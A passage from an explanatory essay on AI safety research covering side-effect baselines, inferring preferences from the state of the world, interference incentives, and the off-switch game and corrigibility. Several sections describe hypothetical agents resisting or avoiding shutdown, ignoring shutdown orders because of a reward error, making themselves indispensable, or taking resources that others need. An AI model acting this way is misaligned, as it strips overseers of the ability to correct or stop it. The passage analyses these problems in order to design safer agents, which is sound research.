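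In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) rewrite the method to make these inputs explicit. They treat the state of the room as Alice's choice from all the states she could have left it in. Each state's score is the average reward of the histories that lead to it from a specified time in the past, and Alice is more likely to choose a state with a higher score. The designer therefore has to supply the starting time, Alice's reliability and the list of other possible states.

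### Learning the past instead of enumerating it

Summing over every history is possible only in tiny worlds, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the sum with samples. They trained one neural network to predict the action that led to a state and another to predict the state before that action, which lets the robot simulate backwards from what it sees. The robot then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, assuming Alice acts on its current guess at her reward. If a vase breaks in the forward simulation but is whole in the backward one, the robot lowers its estimate of the reward for broken vases. It repeats this process until the two simulations match.

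Lindner, Shah and colleagues wanted the robot to learn its own features, but they could not let it learn them from the observed state alone. A flexible enough reward function would probably give 1 point to exactly that state and 0 to every other. That reward fits the evidence perfectly, but it is a crude form of the starting-state baseline. RLSP therefore depends on a limited list of features to keep it from becoming a baseline. The designer supplies this list, or the robot learns it separately from other experience.

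The networks also discard most of what the designer knows about the earlier state. The paper's example is a person leaving San Francisco airport, who took a different flight if they came from Tokyo than if they came from New York. Without that information, the robot could infer that the earlier state was the same as the observed one and that Alice did nothing. This didn't happen in the experiments, and a version that restored some of the information performed about the same.

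For comparison, they built an agent that uses the observed state purely as an anchor. It ignores history and earns reward for having the observed state's features. They tested both agents on simulated bodies and gave each agent one or more states from an expert's behaviour. The table shows average scores over three runs with a single state.

| Task | Expert | Simulated past | Anchor only |
|---|---|---|---|
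| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| "Cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| "Cheetah" running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The scores for running forwards varied too much between runs to show which agent was better, but the anchored agent clearly did better at running backwards. A runner's state includes its speed, so an agent that keeps the same speed and posture keeps running. The anchored agent failed when the task was less like holding a pose. Only the agent that simulated the past came close to copying an expert cheetah that balanced on its front leg.

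In the battery world, the anchor agent concluded that it should never use up the batteries. It also broke the vase in the first world, because of an arbitrary zero like those in the third section. The feature counted broken vases, so its value in the observed state was 0 and the agent gave it no weight. Lindner, Shah and colleagues expect that the agent would have spared the vase if the feature had counted unbroken ones. RLSP avoided the vase with the same encoding because it took into account what Alice would have done.

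### The pull towards leaving things alone

Even with a good list of features, RLSP will probably infer a reward that rates the observed state very highly, because it assumes that Alice was heading for that state. Shah and colleagues expect this reward to encourage the robot to stand still if it can. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The bias is weaker than a baseline, as the apple-picking robot shows, but it also favours leaving things as they are.

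The bias suits a room that people have already arranged to their liking, but it conflicts with requests for change. If Alice's room is a mess and she asks the robot to tidy it, the inferred reward won't favour tidiness, and the robot has to weigh that reward against her request.

That makes λ important, and there is no clear way to set it. In the grid worlds, Lindner, Shah and colleagues knew that the specified reward led to bad behaviour, so they raised the weight of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. With a real request, nobody would know in advance that the specified reward led to bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do, such as reach a door, from what she wanted to keep, such as the vase. The robot would then ignore her goal and add only her preferences about what to keep to its own task. People's goals differ more than their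 preferences about things like broken vases, so observing several people might help to separate the two.

In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) take a conflict between the two rewards as a sign that at least one is wrong. Their robot simulates a mixture of the behaviour each reward leads to, infers a reward that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with different proportions. This produces a spread of rewards between the original two. They prove that following any reward in this spread does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the original two.

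They tested the idea in a kitchen where the robot can turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse any step. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and wait. Their method balanced the two rewards better than the alternatives did, although the robot sometimes did nothing at all. To make the robot stop in time, they penalised any action that left less attainable value than doing nothing would have, and counted only losses. This penalty uses an inaction baseline of the kind that doesn't cancel, so they still relied on a baseline to choose actions, even though they inferred what people want from evidence.

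Inference from the state can't fully replace side-effect penalties. A penalty can limit how far an agent changes the world even when the agent is badly wrong about what people want. An inferred reward sets no such limit, so a capable agent that maximises a mistaken one may do a great deal of damage. But inference permits changes that people want, which a penalty can discourage. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that is asked to get coffee and buys it instead of making it, because the penalty for making it would include the effects on the water and the coffee maker.

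The two approaches are also hard to compare in the environments researchers built to test penalties. For example, nobody arranged the sushi restaurant before the agent arrived, so its starting state contains no evidence about what anyone wants.

### States that nobody chose

People can benefit from a state they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. We want it there, but it is there in spite of what people have done, so RLSP would not infer that we value it. A starting-state baseline would protect the oxygen if its features included the air's composition. Shah and colleagues think this limitation of RLSP matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems.

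People can also be stuck with a state they dislike, which is harder for a defender of the method to answer. The defender can reply that an anchor based on evidence is better than a stipulated one because further evidence can overturn it. Shah's dissertation supports this reply by using the state of the world to form a robot's prior in an assistance game, and the robot updates that prior as it interacts with people.

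Suppose the bulb over Alice's stairs has failed and the ceiling is too high for her to reach. The robot starts with a 90% probability that she wants light there. It wrongly assumes that she could have changed the bulb on each of three evenings, losing 1 point for the effort and gaining 3 if she wants light. On that assumption, the probability that she would have left the stairs dark on any one evening is 12% if she wants light and 73% if she doesn't. After three dark evenings, the robot's probability that she wants light has fallen to 4%.

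Now Alice asks the robot to change the bulb. If the robot thinks she is 20 times as likely to ask when she wants light as when she doesn't, the probability that she wants light rises only to 44%. So evidence can overturn the anchor, but one plain request isn't enough. An agent with a starting-state penalty would act more readily, because it would change the bulb as soon as the reward for the task exceeded the penalty.

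The robot does much better if it considers that Alice may have had no choice. If it assigns a 20% chance to her being unable to reach the bulb, its probability that she wants light is still 78% after three dark evenings. If it then learns that she owns no ladder, that probability returns to 90%. The defender's reply therefore works only if the robot considers this explanation. Otherwise, each further dark evening makes the robot more confident in its mistaken belief that she doesn't want light.

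Freedman and colleagues describe the options in this kind of inference as the states a person could have reached in the time available. Their general advice is to err towards assuming that people had too many options. This suits Alice's case badly, because assuming she had an option she lacked makes the dark stairs look deliberate. One of their own tests shows the same problem. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot also knew of a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. It assumed that the person had rejected that route, and badly misjudged what they wanted.

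RLSP therefore justifies the starting-state baseline for things that people could easily have changed and often had the chance to, such as a vase in a busy hallway. It gives no support to the baseline for oxygen or a vase in a far corner, and it can make a bad starting state look better than it is, as with the dark stairs.

A robot may correctly account for people's options and still not know what to do. Lindner, Shah and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is good evidence that Bob valued an hour of his own time more than a tidy room, but no evidence that he values an hour of the robot's time more than a tidy room. The robot would therefore do better to ask him.

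## Default actions and the incentive to interfere

Until Bob answers, the robot has to do something. It could keep its options open, which the first section presented as a way to be careful without a baseline. But much of what other people do uses things up. If somebody eats the last sandwich, the robot can no longer serve it. A robot that protects its own options may therefore have a reason to stop people from doing ordinary things.

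### A reward for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues have the agent prepare for a randomly drawn next task, which is to reach some state from wherever the current task ends. While the agent works on its current task, it receives an extra reward at each step:

future-task reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^(steps needed to reach goal i)

F(i) is the probability of task i, which Krakovna and colleagues make the same for every state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a goal ten steps away counts for about 0.90, and a goal the agent can no longer reach counts for 0. D is 1 when the current task ends. Before then it is 1 − γ, which they treat as the chance that the task ends at any given step. β sets the weight of future tasks, and they choose the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

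An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state, which amounts to having a single future task. If the job requires something irreversible, the agent loses that reward however it does the job, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. With many future tasks, it still has a reason to avoid damage that would prevent the tasks it can still do.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference relative to a *baseline policy*, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so only the extra reward remains. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy earns more of this reward from the initial state than the baseline policy does. An agent with no task would then still have a reason to depart from the default.

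Their example has two states. The world starts in state 0. The default action moves it to state 1, from which there is no way back, and the other action keeps it in state 0. We can think of state 0 as a full plate and state 1 as an empty one. Let β be 1, let γ be 0.9, and let the two goals be equally likely. The reward at the first step is the same either way. After that, the default earns a discounted total of

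γ × F(1) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

while staying in state 0 earns

γ × [F(0) + γ × F(1)] = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.45) = 0.855

From state 0 the agent can still reach both goals, and staying there only delays reaching goal 1 by one step. Staying is better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1). To remove the incentive, goal 1 would have to be at least 10 times as likely as goal 0 when γ is 0.9, and at least 100 times as likely when γ is 0.99. A uniform prior makes the two goals equally likely, so the incentive remains. This is a small example of what Turner calls power-seeking, in which an agent takes resources and so prevents their use for other purposes.

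### Crediting only what would have been possible anyway

Krakovna and colleagues repair the reward by adding an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. For each future task, both agents head for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent earns credit only when both have arrived:

credit for goal i = γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the real agent needs to reach the goal, and n′ is the number the reference agent needs. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the credit is 0. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in state 1 after the first step, so goal 0 no longer earns anything. Staying in state 0 now earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, which is less than the 0.45 for following the default.

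Proposition 2 generalises this result. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, no policy earns more future-task reward than the baseline policy. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, so the credit for a goal is at most γ^n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^n′ for every goal at every step. Unlike the inaction term in Turner and colleagues' option-value rule, which cancels out, this baseline affects behaviour, because the formula penalises falling behind the reference agent but gives no extra credit for getting ahead of it.

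The restriction to deterministic worlds matters because, when outcomes are random, the agent can still have a reason to interfere even with the repair. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where a person walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the agent simulates the default separately from what really happens, and consider only tasks that need the vase, without discounting. If the agent does nothing, the real and simulated vases each survive 90% of the time, so both survive, and the agent earns credit, 81% of the time. If the agent blocks the person, the real vase always survives, so the agent earns credit 90% of the time.

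The incentive disappears if the simulation uses the same chance events as the real world, so that the person stumbles in both or in neither. Doing nothing then also earns credit 90% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison but don't see how to make it outside a simulator, because nobody can replay the real world's chance events.

### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in five small worlds. In Sushi, the restaurant from the first section, interference means taking the dish off the belt. The other four worlds test for side effects. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase. In Box, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it either into a corner, where it gets stuck, or to one side. The last two are versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them sooner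 by trapping boxes.

The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. The exact agents computed the future-task reward directly, while the approximate ones estimated it with a small neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
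| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agent took the dish every time when it had no baseline and never took it when it had one. The agent rewarded for being able to return to the start also left the dish alone, but only because the belt moves whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore never return to the start, so its extra reward is always 0.

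Adding the baseline made no difference in the four side-effect worlds. Nothing in those worlds moves unless the agent moves it, so doing nothing removes no options. The evidence that an agent preserving option value needs a baseline therefore comes from a single world with one moving dish. This evidence is clear because the two exact agents differed only in the baseline, but it concerns agents with a uniform prior over goals.

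### A bad prior or a missing default

A defender of reward inference can attribute the problem to that prior. A uniform prior makes a task that needs the uneaten dish as likely as any other, and contains no information about the diner's wish to eat in peace. A good posterior would include that wish. Suppose that taking the dish gives the robot an extra 5% chance of being able to do a later task worth 10 points, and that the posterior gives a 90% probability that the diner loses 8 points by going hungry. The expected gain from taking the dish is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 7.2, so the robot leaves it on the belt without needing a baseline.

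But making "the dish has been eaten" a more likely future goal helps only a little, as the two-state example shows, because the agent can keep the dish and plan to hand it over later. The diner wants to eat now, while the agent is still busy with its first task, and the future-task reward has no term for this. Turner and colleagues' option-value rule does, because it includes the average reward of the present state as well as the value the agent could attain later.

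The future-task reward also depends only on the agent's own abilities, whereas *Be Considerate* counts other agents' prospects. In its version for agents that work at the same time, the acting agent gets a share of the reward it expects the others to receive. An agent that keeps a tool after finishing with it therefore loses reward, because somebody else can't work without the tool. The shared reward also protects the diner, as long as the agent's beliefs about other people include somebody who wants to eat.

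Critics can answer that interference is defined relative to a default, and a posterior over rewards doesn't contain one. If the sushi has gone off, a robot with an excellent posterior will take it away, which is interference by Krakovna and colleagues' definition even if the diner would be grateful. So a defender can't promise an agent that never interferes in this sense, only one that interferes when people would probably want it to. Critics can add that a baseline also protects processes nobody thought of. Without one, a robot whose hypothesis space omits the diner's wish will take the dish to gain half a point.

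The experiments can test the critics' claim that, with a uniform prior over goals, preserving option value leads to interference and a baseline prevents it. No agent had a prior that included what the diner wanted, so the experiments can't test the defender's reply. Krakovna and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the distribution of tasks from human feedback. A fair test would put an agent with such a prior and no baseline in the restaurant and count how often it took the dish, preferably with some diners who wanted the dish removed.

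Krakovna and colleagues doubt that human feedback alone would be reliable, since its reliability depends on how varied the situations are where people give it. They suggest that a reward for avoiding side effects could serve as the prior for a learned reward. The robot would then start with a default and give it up where it had evidence about what people want.

### What being switched off is worth

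The repaired reward compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which can again lead the agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe, instead of at the moment of rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

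An agent that is uncertain about the reward may have a reason to allow it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the off switch. The robot wants what the person wants but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. Being off is worth 0, "without loss of generality". If U is the value of the action, then

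incentive to wait = average of [chance that the person allows the action × U] − the larger of (average of U) and 0

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that the robot never loses by waiting for the person's decision if the person always chooses correctly, because such a person stops the action only when it would do harm. If the robot is certain of the action's utility, U, waiting is optimal only if the person is never wrong. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler alone in a driverless car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

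*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) makes the fallible case easy to calculate by giving the person a fixed probability of choosing correctly. In an invented example, a robot is helping to move a wardrobe and considers turning it on the stairs. The turn is worth 10 points if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly. The person judges correctly 80% of the time. If the robot thinks the turn has a 60% chance of going well, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, so the robot waits.

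The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Turn goes well or badly | Off | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 or −10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Wait |
| Original, 5 added to everything | 15 or −5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| Switching off drops the wardrobe | 10 or −10 | −5 | 2 | 1.8 | Act |
| Dropped wardrobe, 5 added to everything | 15 or −5 | 0 | 7 | 6.8 | Act |
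| Original, but 90% sure of the turn | 10 or −10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Act |

Adding 5 points to every outcome doesn't change the robot's choice, so "off" can safely be assigned the value 0. The choice depends on how acting compares with being off. The turn has the same two possible values in the second and fourth rows, but the robot waits in one and acts in the other. If switching off drops the wardrobe, a person who wrongly stops a good turn loses 15 points instead of 10, and a person who rightly stops a bad one avoids a loss of only 5. With the original probabilities, the robot stops deferring once the loss from dropping the wardrobe exceeds about 4.5 points.

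This belief about the comparison meets the first section's test for a reference point because it determines which choice the robot treats as safe. It is an assumption rather than a convention, since people can check what happens when the robot loses power on the stairs.

As in the earlier examples, the choice of zero can still affect a worst-case planner. Suppose the turn is worth 10 points under one hypothesis and −5 under the other, while being off is worth 0 and 5. With the same 80% reliable person, waiting is worth 8 and 3, so a worst-case planner waits. Subtracting 5 from every score under the second hypothesis makes being off worth 0 under both. Acting then scores 10 and −10, and waiting scores 8 and −2, so the planner switches itself off, although people's wishes haven't changed.

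*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and asks whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. That would have a drawback, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced the value it produced.

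A wrong belief can also remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. For half of all people, the faulty robot believes that an action that loses 50 points will gain 54. It ignores their order to shut down because it believes that continuing is better than being off, whatever they want. The error loses 2.5 points on average, which is more than the 2 points the game can yield at best.

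Carey then tries changing the reward for being off. If this reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If it equals the reward the robot expects from carrying on, the robot is indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so gives it even a slight advantage. Building in obedience to the shutdown order works better, raising the expected value to 0.9 points, but only if the robot cannot avoid the place where it can receive the order.

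### When people can't afford to switch it off

An obedient agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot has rewired a house so that the heating fails without it. Leaving the robot on is worth −10 to the household, and switching it off is worth −30. A sensible owner never switches it off, so the robot never has to disobey. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, rule this out with a condition they call *caution*, which requires the expected value to people of shutting the agent down to be at least 0. They prove that if an agent is cautious and obedient, and its overseer asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, the expected outcome for people is also worth at least 0.

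Here 0 stands for a "neutral" level of value, and the choice of that level can determine whether the robot passes the test. Adding 5 points to everything in the wardrobe table didn't change the robot's choice, but adding 30 points to every outcome in the heating example makes being off worth 0, and the robot passes. Carey and Everitt note that we can always shift the scale so that 0 is the required level, but someone still has to specify that level.

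Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the condition in a design where deference doesn't depend on a reward posterior. The agent has five separate rewards, weighted so that waiting for human approval takes priority over everything else and the ordinary task comes last. To prove that the agent benefits people, Nayebi still assumes that immediate shutdown has an average value of at least 0 across the possible starting states. For agents that act over many steps, Nayebi measures benefit by subtracting the value of shutting down at the start, so shutdown is the explicit reference point. The reward for low impact also compares each action with doing nothing, even though the agent doesn't have that option.

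### Defaults that cause harm

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. That assumption is reasonable for a lawnmower, but the value of cutting the power to a driverless car depends on how fast it is going and what is in front of it.

Krakovna describes a car that has to reach the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, if the agent then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The stepwise-inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to brake, just as the agent in the first section had no reason to close the front door, and it would probably penalize braking. A baseline of inaction from the start gives the right answer here, because it compares what happens with what would have happened if the car had stayed parked.

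Doing nothing is the wrong default if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The future-task reward with a baseline has the same fault in this case. The car in the baseline soon crashes, so the agent earns credit only for goals that could also be reached with a wrecked car. By Proposition 2, letting go of the wheel in a deterministic world earns at least as much of this reward as any other policy.

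A commenter on Vika's post suggested comparing both outcomes with the present state, since hitting somebody changes more than braking does. Turner liked the idea but warned that it gives the agent a strong reason to resist shutdown, because the agent is currently on and being switched off counts as a large change. Turner instead suggested training a simpler policy that behaves normally and using it as the default in place of inaction. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a safe policy, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

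Inaction can also be too attractive. In a chaotic world, almost any movement leads to a future unlike the one in which the agent did nothing. This makes it even harder to choose a λ that prevents damage but still lets the agent act. Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents get better at predicting such differences.

An agent with a reward posterior avoids the worst of this. It doesn't need to be told that steering is the default, because every plausible reward function penalises a crash. But it may still want to ask a person before doing something unusual, and the off-switch game has no penalty for waiting. In the first row of the wardrobe table, waiting is better than acting by 2 points, so a delay that lowered the reward by more than 2 would make the robot act without asking. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while its passenger takes two seconds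 to answer. With a good posterior, the car could choose to slow down while it waits, provided the designer has given it that option as well as acting, waiting and switching off.
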